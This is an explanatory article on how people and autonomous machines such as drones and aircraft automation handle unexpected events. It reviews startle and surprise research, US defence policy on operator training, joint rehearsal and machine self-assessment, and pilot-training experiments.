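# Handling unexpected situations in teams of people and autonomous machines

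## What counts as a surprise when people work with autonomous machines?

Drones, robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents now share work with people in aviation, industry and the armed forces. Eventually the machine or its surroundings will behave in a way that nobody on the team expected, and the people and the machine will have to handle it together. Much of the research on this problem, and much of the vocabulary, comes from the airline cockpit, where pilots have shared control with automation for decades. Three remedies recur in research and policy: training the operators, rehearsing missions with people and machines together, and building machines that can detect and report situations they can't handle.

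An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions within set limits, whereas plain automation follows a fixed routine. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) that autonomy results from delegating a decision to an authorised entity. This view is useful because a person who has delegated a decision no longer knows exactly what the outcome will be. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the field by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), describes autonomous systems more narrowly, as able to adapt to unforeseen events during operation. That is a reasonable goal, but including it in the definition assumes the ability that is in doubt, so the broader definition is safer.

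Every autonomous machine has design limits, the range of conditions for which its makers built and tested it. *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the Board's demand that people be able to tell whether a system is working within its "envelope of competence", which means much the same as design limits.

A human-autonomy team consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous systems with distinct roles, who depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Imagine a drone crew that photographs damaged bridges after a flood. The navigator, a person, picks the route and sets the permitted height and speed at each target. The photographer, also a person, works the camera and needs the aircraft at a particular height and speed to get a sharp picture. The pilot is software. It flies the drone and decides by itself how to get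 from one target to the next within the navigator's restrictions. Nobody in this crew can produce a usable photograph alone. (Researchers have run crews of this make-up through simulated missions.)

Both people have a mental model of the software pilot, a working understanding of how it behaves that they use to predict what will happen next. They built this model from a manual, a course and a few dozen flights, and it is bound to be incomplete.

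### Surprise and startle

Surprise is the mismatch between what someone expected and what happened, even if nothing dramatic occurs. If the software pilot has always sent a message on reaching a target, the navigator is surprised when no message comes.

Startle is the fast, involuntary stress reaction to a sudden, intense event. Landman (2019), in a thesis on airline pilots, puts the first measurable signs at 10 to 20 milliseconds after the stimulus: the eyes blink, the face and neck muscles contract, and the person stops what they were doing. Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. Lightning that hits an aircraft in a thunderstorm will startle a crew who knew it might happen, while a failure that is merely confusing can surprise them without startling them.

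Official usage blurs startle and surprise. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) quotes a US Federal Aviation Administration definition of startle that includes the violation of a pilot's expectations. The distinction matters for training. If startle causes most of the harm, it makes sense to teach people to calm down, or perhaps to expose them to loud noises until they flinch less. If surprise causes most of it, they need help making sense of situations that seem inexplicable.

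The evidence is mixed on whether startle or surprise is worse for pilots. *Evaluating Startle, Surprise, and Distraction*, an analysis of aircraft incident and accident reports, builds on an earlier finding that startle may trouble crews less than surprise, and that poor performance after a startle most likely stems from a surprise or distraction at the same moment. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in an experiment with 26 professional pilots. Each pilot flew eight short scenarios in a moving simulator, with events such as a lightning strike, a load of cargo that broke loose and a main display that went black. As they flew, the pilots listened to numbers over a headset and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. After each flight, they rated their startle and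 surprise on scales from one to five. Each extra point of startle was associated with responses 49 milliseconds slower. Surprise was not significantly associated with response speed after the analysis accounted for startle and for differences between scenarios and pilots.

That is decent evidence that startle reduces attention, but rather weak evidence that surprise has no effect on it. Chen and colleagues suspect that their events were too simple to require much rethinking, and a pilot with a backup display in view is unlikely to puzzle over a blank screen for long. The clicking task also covered only the 28 seconds after each event. According to Diarra and colleagues, startle slows simple reactions for one to three seconds and disrupts how people process information for 30 to 60 seconds, whereas surprise lasts longer when people have to revise what they expect. An experiment that measures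 people for only half a minute will therefore tend to detect the effects of startle but miss much of the effect of surprise.

### What a surprised operator has to do

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines older theories of perception, sense-making and stress into a model of what happens to a pilot when something unexpected occurs. Landman later reprinted and tested the model. It centres on frames, which are stories, maps or plans that link separate observations and give them meaning. Frames consist partly of mental models. In ordinary work, a person perceives something, interprets it through the active frame, acts, and sees the result. Each result that fits the frame strengthens it.

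Suppose the height sensor sticks at 120 metres while the drone slowly sinks. The software pilot reports 120 metres and the navigator's screen shows the same figure, but the photographer sees the rooftops getting larger.

Somebody has to notice the mismatch, which happens only once it passes a certain threshold. People easily miss faint cues that seem unlikely under the active frame. The photographer may well zoom out a little and carry on. Landman showed how strongly an expectation can distort perception. In that work, Landman misled non-pilots about their aircraft's bank angle, first in a simulator and then in real flight. When they had to level the wings, the false expectation led them to misread the instrument that shows the horizon and steer the wrong way. A few took a very long time to correct the mistake.

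Once the photographer has noticed the discrepancy, she may still be able to explain it without giving up her belief that the drone is at 120 metres. She can decide that she misjudged the rooftops, which leaves her frame unchanged, or she can add a detail to the frame, such as that the ground rises here. She has to give up the belief only if neither explanation works. People avoid doing so, perhaps because it takes the most effort, so the model includes another threshold before that step.

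Then she needs a new explanation, or frame. If it occurs to her that the height reading is wrong, the puzzling observations make sense and the right response is fairly obvious. She warns the navigator, who orders a climb, and the result of the climb tests the new frame. It is worse if she drops the old frame and finds nothing to replace it, because she then has no guide to what deserves attention. She only reacts to events as they happen, and she may fix on a single detail and neglect everything else.

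Stress does the most damage in the middle of this sequence. Seeing a flashing light or pulling a lever takes little thought, but replacing one explanation with another requires a person to hold several facts in mind, see how they relate, ignore irrelevant ones and switch between tasks. Stress impairs all of these abilities. It also draws attention away from goals and plans towards whatever looks threatening, and makes people prefer familiar, simple solutions even when there are signs that these do not fit. Surprise itself causes some of this stress, because the workload jumps just as a person realises that she has misunderstood the situation.

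Landman tested part of this with twenty airline pilots who had just had refresher training in recovering from a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less closely and reported more confusion when the stall came without warning than when they expected it. Their heart rates did not differ significantly between the two conditions. That fits the view that the trouble comes chiefly from the mismatch, with stress making it worse, although heart rate is a crude measure and pilots in a simulator always partly expect something to go wrong. In both conditions, all twenty also immediately tried to roll the wings level, which was contrary to the procedure, so it seems that knowing what is coming does not change some first reactions.

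### Four sources of surprise

The source of a surprise matters a good deal to the people who prepare a team. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the Federal Aviation Administration, distinguishes unexpected events that someone could in theory have anticipated from those that nobody could. The flood crew can meet both kinds.

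An outside event may catch both the person and the machine unprepared. For example, smoke from a burning warehouse may drift across the next bridge when the navigator planned for clear air and the software's makers never tested it in smoke. Planners can foresee many kinds of outside events, but not their details. They know that the weather will change and that other aircraft will stray into the area, but not when or where. Other events are of a kind that planners can't foresee. Probably nobody had anticipated that gulls would mistake a drone for a rival and dive at it before it first happened.

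The machine may have a fault, like the height sensor that sticks. Faults are the easiest surprises to list, because engineers know which parts a drone has and roughly how each can fail. But they cannot list every combination of faults, or what each will look like to a photographer who sees only rooftops.

A machine can also surprise its operators while working exactly as its makers intended. Halfway along the river, the drone turns for home with its battery at 45 per cent. The software has calculated how much energy the return flight will take against a rising headwind and has turned back at the programmed point, but the navigator suspects a malfunction. This is usually called automation surprise, meaning surprise caused by what the machine does or fails to do. The term also covers faults, but Chen (2025), in *Quantifying Startle and Surprise*, describes the typical case as a mismatch between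 the pilot's mental model and the automation's behaviour.

Such surprises are common and mostly harmless. Chen cites a survey in which 200 airline pilots reported about three each per year. Of the 180 cases on record, 90 per cent never put the aircraft into an undesired state and 1 per cent led to damage. But the gaps in understanding behind them can be large. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected behaviours of their automation. Depending on the scenario, 19 to 86 per cent gave a complete and correct answer. Understanding fell as the automation grew more complex, and neither flying experience nor experience with automation made a difference.

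This is in principle the most foreseeable of the four sources, because the rule that turned the drone around is in its program for anyone to read. It is harder to foresee in practice because, as Hancock and colleagues point out, advanced aircraft can be in too many different states for anyone to search them all. For the same reason, "if this, then that" checklists will eventually fail to cover a situation.

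Lastly, the machine's behaviour may have changed since the operators learned it. Until last week the software pilot slowed down before each target, and the photographer timed her shots accordingly. An update has moved the braking point, and her first picture is blurred. An update is certain to change some behaviour, and the maker can list the intended changes but not their side effects. Software that adjusts itself from flight to flight is harder to prepare for, because nobody writes release notes and the maker may discover a change only when the crew does. Experience may even be a disadvantage. Landman and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether expertise helps in unfamiliar situations, and suggested that long practice in normal conditions might make frames rigid.

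These sources can look identical to people on the mission. When the drone leaves its route, the navigator may not be able to tell whether the cause is a gust, a bad compass, the battery rule or last week's update. Each calls for a different response. Overriding the software makes sense if the compass has failed, but could lose the aircraft if the battery rule correctly changed the route.

### Why a person on hand is not enough

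A person whose only job is to monitor and step in when needed gradually loses track of the situation, then has to take over when they most need to understand it. Specialists call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Automation handles routine situations and leaves the rest to people. Landman observes that in airline flying, the situations left to the pilot are typically unforeseen and complex and demand quick judgement, often after a long stretch with little to do. The person monitoring the machine must switch abruptly from a passive role to an active one, and may not know what information the machine was using or why it acted as it did. Pilots who have grown comfortable with the automation hesitate to intervene, and their manual skills may have faded from lack of use. Each of these problems gets worse as emergencies become rarer, so a more reliable machine can leave its operators less able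 to take over when it fails.

For the navigator, this might mean forty quiet minutes followed by a message that the software can no longer hold the drone's course in the smoke. Before she can respond sensibly, she has to find out where the drone is, how much battery it has and what it was trying to do. In the terms of the frame model, she has no active frame to correct and must build one from nothing, under time pressure. In the survey that Chen cites, pilots discovered 89 per cent of the automation surprises themselves, but often after the flight had already been affected. These were airline pilots, who are highly trained and normally work in pairs, so there is little reason to expect a drone crew to do better.

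How closely people watch a machine depends on how much they trust it. Trust calibration means matching how much people rely on a machine to how reliable it is in the current conditions. A crew that relies too heavily on the software will miss its errors, while a crew that has been badly surprised may start overriding sound decisions. Calibration is difficult because reliability can change with conditions. A navigator who has watched the software fly fifty missions without error in clear weather has good reason to leave it alone in clear weather, but has almost no information about what it will do in smoke.

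## Why were training, joint rehearsal and machine self-assessment proposed?

These remedies were proposed, at least in US defence policy, out of concern about trust. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reported that the Pentagon had rushed most of its unmanned systems to war with too little training and no proper plans for using them, and that operators doubted the machines would work as intended. The services were also neglecting functions that already worked, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base after a lost radio link. The report's recommendations included training techniques that explicitly build trust in autonomous systems.

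That aim is slightly odd, because training people to trust an unreliable machine does harm. But the task force worried mostly that the military would use too little autonomy. The surprise it warned of was "capability surprise", meaning an opponent who fields autonomous systems that nobody had planned for. One of its observations points towards the later argument. Troops had adapted their machines to combat in ways that neither the engineers nor the people who wrote the requirements had foreseen. The task force admired this ingenuity, but the adaptations presumably also meant that crews were using machines in conditions nobody had tested them in.

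Three years later, the US Air Force's chief scientist, Mica Endsley, emphasized the team. Her office's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) described people and autonomous systems that share an understanding of the situation and pass control back and forth as it changes. This works only if the people can predict the machine reasonably well. The Board's next study examined what happens when they can't.

### The argument of the 2016 study

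The Defense Science Board wanted the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster, and its 2016 study treated trust as central to that goal. This time the board asked for calibrated trust rather than simply more trust.

The Board contrasted military operations with places like warehouses, where a company can often arrange the surroundings to suit its robots and leave the hard cases to people. An army often can't do this, and its opponents will try to deceive or destroy its machines. The Board assumed that something would eventually go wrong.

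Machines that learn add to the difficulty because their abilities and limits change with use. Engineers' pre-delivery tests and operators' mental models both go out of date. The Board warned that this could lead to "teammate surprise", when the machine's performance no longer matches what its operators expect. This is narrower than automation surprise because it arises only from the machine's learning. Suppose the flood crew's software pilot learns over several windy missions that it can hold the drone steadier by approaching each bridge from downwind. On the next flight, it passes the bridge and turns back towards it. The navigator, who has never seen it do this, thinks it has missed the target.

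To reduce teammate surprise, the Board suggested giving operators a history of the machine's training and experience. A sergeant can similarly use a new arrival's rank and service record to judge roughly what to expect before they have worked together. For the software pilot, the history might list the conditions in which it has flown, the tasks it has mastered and what it has learned since the crew last used it. Elsewhere in the study, the Board called this a "training pedigree" and suggested it would help people anticipate new behaviour.

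Alternatively, people and machines could rehearse missions together. The navigator would then see the downwind approach in practice and expect it afterwards, without having to read anything. The Board hoped that people and machines would each learn to predict the other. It wanted them to train together across a wide range of missions, threats, environments and operators.

Self-assessment was meant to deal with a separate danger, that a machine might operate outside its design limits without anyone noticing. The machine would monitor its condition, such as its battery level, and its surroundings, such as ice on a wing or a false satellite-navigation signal. It would warn its teammates when it had crossed a design limit or was about to.

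The direct way to do this is to write the limits into the software. If the makers tested the drone in winds of up to 12 metres per second, it reports any stronger wind. The Board also proposed a more thorough method, in which the machine runs models and simulations as it works. This might catch the stuck height sensor from the flood crew's earlier flight. A reading of 120 metres is within the limits, but a simulation that accounts for the power going to the motors would predict a descent, so the steady reading would look wrong.

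The Board presented training histories and joint rehearsal as possible approaches and cited no experiments in support of either. In its formal recommendation on engineering, it called for self-monitoring but mentioned neither of them. The Board also described the option of stopping the machine from learning once it is in service, which avoids much of the problem. That would keep the machine from surprising its teammates between updates, but the machine could no longer adapt to an enemy who changes tactics.

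### What each remedy takes for granted

Training operators relies on skills transferring from the events they practise to events that nobody has practised. The navigator may have drilled for a lost radio link, a weak battery and a failed camera. If smoke then blinds the drone's sensors, those drills will help only if part of them still applies, such as the habit of checking the drone's height against a second source.

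Joint rehearsal assumes that the machine will behave in the mission as it did in rehearsal, but the Board proposed it for machines whose behaviour changes. If the software pilot goes on learning after the rehearsal, the navigator's new expectations will go out of date just as her old ones did. I think most of this problem can be solved by rehearsing shortly before the mission, freezing the software in between, and rehearsing again after every update, since an update can invalidate what the crew has learned.

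 Even frozen software can act differently when conditions differ from those of the rehearsal, though, and in an unexpected situation they usually will.

A training history has the same weakness, and it is also harder to interpret than a person's service record. A service record is informative because people know roughly how other people learn. A sergeant can assume that a soldier who has driven trucks for ten years can also drive a van. The Board itself pointed out that a machine's reasoning may differ strikingly from a person's, so operators can't fill the gaps in its record the same way. Software with 2,000 hours of flight over rivers might still fail when low sun reflects off the water, and the navigator couldn't tell that from the number of hours. An opponent could also corrupt the machine's experience by staging misleading situations for it to learn from.

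Self-assessment requires a machine to recognise conditions it was not built for. Strong wind is an easy case because the designers knew wind matters and gave the drone a way to estimate it. If nobody thought of smoke, the software has no limit for it, and perhaps no sensor on board can detect it. The machine must also judge itself with sensors and software that may be faulty. The Board acknowledged part of this difficulty when it wrote that operational boundaries depend on the situation, may change over time and may violate the original design assumptions.

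### Bainbridge's objection

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, made the best-known objection to relying on trained operators long before the Board's proposals. She argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the rare, difficult tasks that automation leaves to people are also hard to train anyone for. Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has predicted, and even when engineers can predict one, they may not know how the plant will behave. Bainbridge also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the control room to supply intelligence.

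Process operators lose manual skills they don't use, much as airline pilots do, yet they need more skill than usual to take over when something is already wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, which is a problem for buyers who automated to save on staff.

This objection will matter more if the armed forces give people more monitoring to do. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. Under the revised doctrine, systems in which a person initiates actions are expected to give way to systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

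Bainbridge still recommended training, but in general strategies instead of specific responses. She also recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator where that is impractical. Regular practice is a good way to counter skill decay. It is less clear that general strategies solve the problem of unlisted faults, because only experiments can show whether the strategies transfer to them.

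Her paper also raises a difficulty for self-assessment. If operators rely on an alarm to tell them when to pay attention, somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. When the software pilot sends no warning, the navigator can't tell whether the drone is within its limits or the software has failed to detect that it has left them. An imperfect warning can still be better than none, but the navigator needs some idea of how often it fails.

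### Does training shift the blame to operators?

Another objection is that training moves responsibility from designers to operators. Suppose the navigator has taken a course that covered the battery rule, and she wrongly overrides the drone when it turns for home. An investigator can call this operator error, even though the designers could have made the drone display its reason for turning back. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the rest. They take the blame when a system they had little control over fails.

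The charge is fair when an organisation uses training as a substitute for better design. But no designer can remove every surprise, so crews will still need preparation. The Board's own work is less open to this criticism. Its 2012 task force named poor design among the main obstacles to wider use of autonomy. In 2016 the Board asked for machines whose state people can observe, whose actions they can predict and correct, and whose decisions they can examine afterwards. Self-assessment also puts some of the burden back on designers, who have to build it.

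### What the rules require in late 2026

The main policy for US weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed machines, so it would not apply to the flood crew's drone even if an army unit flew the mission.

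Of the three remedies, the directive supports operator training most firmly. The military departments must certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities and in the doctrine and procedures for its use. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand how the weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before entering service, and those officials must verify that adequate training is available and that operators and commanders use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

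The earlier version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already required an interface that trained operators could readily understand. The 2023 version adds an example of how to achieve this, which is to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. That might prevent some automation surprises, though it leaves a lot to the designer.

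The directive requires a limited form of self-assessment. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints that fit the commander's intentions, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. A machine can check time and area fairly easily, but recognising conditions that its makers never considered is much harder, and the directive doesn't specifically require it. Its closest provision is a general principle that AI capabilities should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, which is too broad to help an engineer much.

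The directive requires new tests when the software changes after the initial operational testing. Testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states. These tests should show the engineers that the weapon's behaviour has changed. However, the directive does not mention training histories or joint rehearsal with the machine, so crews have no explicit duty to rehearse with the new version.

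The 2023 text still appears to be in force, although a replacement is due. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement seems to have become public by late October. Congress may also add requirements. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal, not yet law, that would require weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and a way to intervene or end an attack.

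The Pentagon may not always follow its own guidelines for responsible AI, which are separate from the directive and less binding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, some of them weapons. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Without monitoring, the department could easily miss the drift in behaviour that worried the Board. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

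Staffing is also a problem for training. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the staff shortage could make it harder to teach service members about AI, including when not to delegate a decision to a machine.

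*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report from a committee that Endsley chaired, is advisory and has no legal force. It called for more research on what to teach human-AI teams, whether training methods from all-human teams carry over, and how to calibrate people's expectations of the machine. The report is more cautious than the directive, which requires the services to train operators but does not establish which kind of training works.

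Rules for automated driving go further on self-assessment. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that can keep their lane on motorway-type roads without the driver's constant attention. The manufacturer declares the conditions in which the system can operate, and the car must detect when they no longer hold and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, usually by stopping. It normally waits at least ten seconds after the prompt before doing so. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles apply a similar principle, but because there may be no driver to take over, the vehicle must reach a safe state by itself.

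These rules make self-assessment easier by tying it to declared conditions. A car can check its speed and the type of road against a list, but the list can't include hazards nobody has foreseen. The rules also cover a person's failure to respond. If a driver doesn't respond, the car does not carry on as before, and under Directive 3000.09 a weapon that needs further operator input may not continue its attack until it receives that input.

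## Can an operator be trained for events nobody foresaw?

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies more often than almost any other operators of automated machines, and the drills work well when the emergency resembles the rehearsal. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how pilots respond when the emergency differs from the rehearsal. They gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots simulated emergencies as they appear in training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies occurred in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

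Geven, an airline pilot, put this down to a lack of practice in recognising emergencies. In a typical drill, the pilot knows that an engine is about to fail. She starts with the right frame, so she rehearses the response but doesn't practise working out what is wrong, which she would have to do in a real emergency.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, the stall experiment with twenty pilots described earlier, measured more exactly how much surprise impairs performance. To make the surprise genuine, Landman, Groen and colleagues told the pilots that the stall exercises were over and that a session on sensory illusions had begun. Just before the stall, they asked each pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale posted low in the cockpit, which drew his eyes away from the instruments.

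The first priority in a stall is to push the nose down. Sixteen of the twenty pilots did this properly when they expected the stall, but only six did when they did not expect it. The number who disconnected the automatic throttle early enough fell from eleven to six, and performance on the other two scored steps dropped similarly. No pilot met more criteria when surprised than when warned.

Even so, all twenty pilots recovered the aircraft, and surprise increased the average height loss by only about 190 feet. Surprise made a practised skill less orderly, but the pilots could still use it. Many also missed steps when they knew the stall was coming, so the short refresher had not made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that more thorough training might have protected them better.

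### Air France 447 and the rules on surprise

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals over the Atlantic blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded repeatedly. All 228 people on board died. Each part of the situation was manageable, and a crew who had expected unreliable airspeed would probably have held the aircraft level and waited for the readings to return.

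The French investigators' final report on Air France 447, published in 2012, asked regulators to build surprise into simulator scenarios and to prepare crews for unexpected, emotionally charged situations. The crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York, a few months before Air France 447, also contributed to the change in training. Its crew had also pulled back on the controls in an unexpected stall.

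European rules now require airlines to cover startle and surprise in their training. *Startle Effect Management*, a 2018 report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European regulator, lists three kinds of training where the subject belongs. Crew resource management teaches teamwork and decision-making on the flight deck. Evidence-based training builds the syllabus around the hazards and skills that operational data show to matter. Upset prevention and recovery teaches pilots to avoid and escape extreme attitudes and stalls. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in full stalls and upsets in a simulator, and Federal Aviation Administration guidance recommends adding surprise to that training.

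These rules cover what to teach in much more detail than how to teach it. NLR observed that knowledge of how to train pilots effectively to manage startle and surprise was limited. Airlines therefore had to teach it without good evidence on how to do so, and most of the experiments below are attempts to provide that evidence.

### Making practice less predictable

If predictable drills are the problem, making them unpredictable may help. Landman's group at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, tried this in 2018 with twenty airline pilots. The pilots practised in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them knew only slightly.

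The practice was based on the principle that a pilot who loses control of the roll at low speed should reduce power. When an engine fails on such an aircraft, the thrust of the other swings the nose to one side and rolls the wings. The pilot can hold the aircraft straight with the rudder and the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, but these work only while enough air flows over them. Below about 80 knots, they can't overcome the thrust of a working engine at high power. Opening the throttle, the natural response when an aircraft feels slow, makes the roll worse.

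Each pilot flew 14 short runs, about 30 minutes of flying in all, during which an engine failed or the rudder jammed. Ten pilots had predictable practice. They knew beforehand what would fail and what to do about it, and they flew all the runs with one type of failure before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. After trying to cope with a fault, they learned what it was and how to handle it, then faced a different version of it. The researchers mixed the order of these pilots' failures and varied the timing, the affected side, the wind and the visibility. These pilots generally took longer to identify the faults during practice, as the researchers intended.

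All twenty pilots then faced two surprises. In the first, the airspeed indicator began to read too low after take-off, and the error grew by one knot every second. The fault had nothing to do with engines or rudders. To identify it, a pilot had to notice that the aircraft's pitch, climb and handling did not fit the speed on the display.

The other surprise required the pilots to apply the principle they had practised to a new combination of faults. At an unfamiliar airport, the right engine lost more than half its thrust shortly before lift-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each kind of fault separately, but nobody had taught them how to land with both.

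| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprise that used the practised principle** | | |
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Throttle setting on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Ease of understanding, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |
| **Surprise that did not use it** | | |
| Time to identify the fault | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Ease of understanding, out of 5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

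In the engine test, four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air, and four more came down off the runway. Three of them reacted to the loss of roll control by adding power. The pilots with varied practice also found the events less surprising. The differences between the groups in this test were statistically significant.

The airspeed test showed no clear benefit from varied practice. Pilots who had it were no less surprised by the faulty indicator than the other pilots and found it no easier to understand. They identified it 18 seconds sooner on average, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Each group had only nine usable times, so the experiment might have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no good evidence of one.

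Together, the tests suggest that varied practice improved the pilots' mental model of how thrust, speed and control affect each other. When a new problem depended on that relationship, they could work out an answer that nobody had taught them. When it depended on something else, they did no better than pilots without the training. Landman told PsyPost that pilots who train this way seem to build better mental models, which is a more modest claim than that they become good at handling surprise. Instructors can prepare pilots for an event without foreseeing it, but only if the training covers the principle that the event depends on.

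For the flood crew, this would mean organising practice around a few relationships that many failures share. One might be that any height reading can be wrong and needs checking against another source. A navigator who has practised with many kinds of faulty reading could probably deal with a new one, such as the stuck sensor. The same practice would help her little when the software has learned a new way to approach a bridge.

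The result of nine landings against two is striking, but each group had only ten pilots. The researchers assigned most of them at random and moved three to keep the groups balanced. They tested the pilots in the same session as the training, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted until the pilots' next simulator check. The varied group met more versions of each failure, met them in mixed order, and had to diagnose them without help, and any one of these differences might account for most of the effect. The predictable practice was also very repetitive, and some airlines already vary their training more.

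### Routines for the first minute

Another approach teaches people how to respond to any surprise, whatever the emergency. This is closer to the general strategies that Bainbridge recommended. Several airlines and research groups have devised short routines of this kind, usually with an acronym, in which the pilot calms down and looks around before trying to solve the problem.

Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested one that they named COOL. The steps are:

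- Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
- Observe: call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing, without yet trying to explain it.
- Outline: say what does and doesn't make sense, and form a diagnosis.
- Lead: state a plan and carry it out.

Twelve airline pilots learned the routine in a ten-minute briefing and practised it in the simulator. Twelve others flew the same practice runs without the routine. Each pilot then flew alone through four events, including a flap that failed to extend on one wing and a piece of cargo that slid towards the tail and forced the nose up. The researchers scored the pilots against a list of sensible actions.

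The routine improved decisions. Pilots who used it met 60 per cent of the criteria for good decision-making, compared with 34 per cent for the others. The criteria included climbing higher for a larger safety margin and leaving the flaps alone when using them might cause trouble. One pilot without the routine selected full flaps after the cargo had shifted and lost control of the aircraft.

The routine also made the first response worse. On immediate tasks such as stopping a roll or keeping up speed, the pilots with the routine met 55 per cent of the criteria, compared with 78 per cent for the others. The instructors had stressed that flying the aircraft came first, and every pilot had agreed. But when the cargo broke loose, five of the eight pilots whose recordings the researchers could check began calling out instrument readings before they had brought the nose down, and one of them breathed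 deeply and recited his altitude while the aircraft was stalling.

Such mistakes might become rarer with more practice. Landman and colleagues also suggest that pilots may have been unnaturally eager to try out what they had just learned, and that the routine should perhaps begin with an instruction to fly the aircraft. But calling out readings too early doesn't seem to explain all the harm the routine did. Four pilots with the routine let the aircraft bank too far when the flap failed. Recordings survive for two of them, and neither had started calling out readings before recovering. Just having a procedure in mind may take up some attention.

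Both groups met exactly half of the criteria for identifying the fault, and none of the 24 pilots worked out that cargo had shifted. Better diagnosis therefore does not explain the better decisions. The pilots apparently chose actions that were safe under several possible causes, which is a useful skill when nobody has foreseen the event and the cause may stay unknown until after landing.

*Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes research that gives diagnosis a bigger role. Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain, gave crews targeted training for the startled moments after an emergency begins. In his high-altitude scenario, success depended most on whether the crew identified the problem, while in the low-altitude one, time management also predicted performance. Trained crews performed equally well in both scenarios, which Gillen took as a sign that the training works broadly, according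 to the Flight Safety Foundation. Two scenarios are weak evidence for that, but the importance of time fits with the COOL results. A routine that takes a few seconds does little harm at cruising altitude but may be very harmful just after take-off.

The flood crew usually has more time. If the drone can hover, the navigator can stop it in clear air and then breathe, observe and plan. If the drone is drifting towards a bridge, she should move it first.

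### Do people use the routines when it counts?

NLR ran the largest of these trials that followed pilots back to work. It worked with the Dutch airline KLM to develop a routine called Unload, Roll, Power, named after the standard recovery from an aircraft upset. Pilots first sit back, breathe and check on their colleague (unload), then gather information without interpreting it (roll), and then decide what to do (power). Forty-four KLM pilots had a 90-minute class and about an hour of coaching in the simulator.

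Nineteen of the pilots had usable results from test scenarios flown both before and after the course. The number who called out what they observed before interpreting it rose from eight to sixteen, and the number who checked on their colleague rose from four to thirteen. However, there was no untrained comparison group, and the pilots faced an electrical failure in the first test and a lightning strike in the last, so some of the change may reflect the different scenarios or an hour of extra practice. Self-control, as the instructors judged it, did not improve. Some of the new habits also faded within the session. Across the whole trial, the share of pilots who used deep breathing fell from 71 per cent in the test after the class to 50 per cent in the last test.

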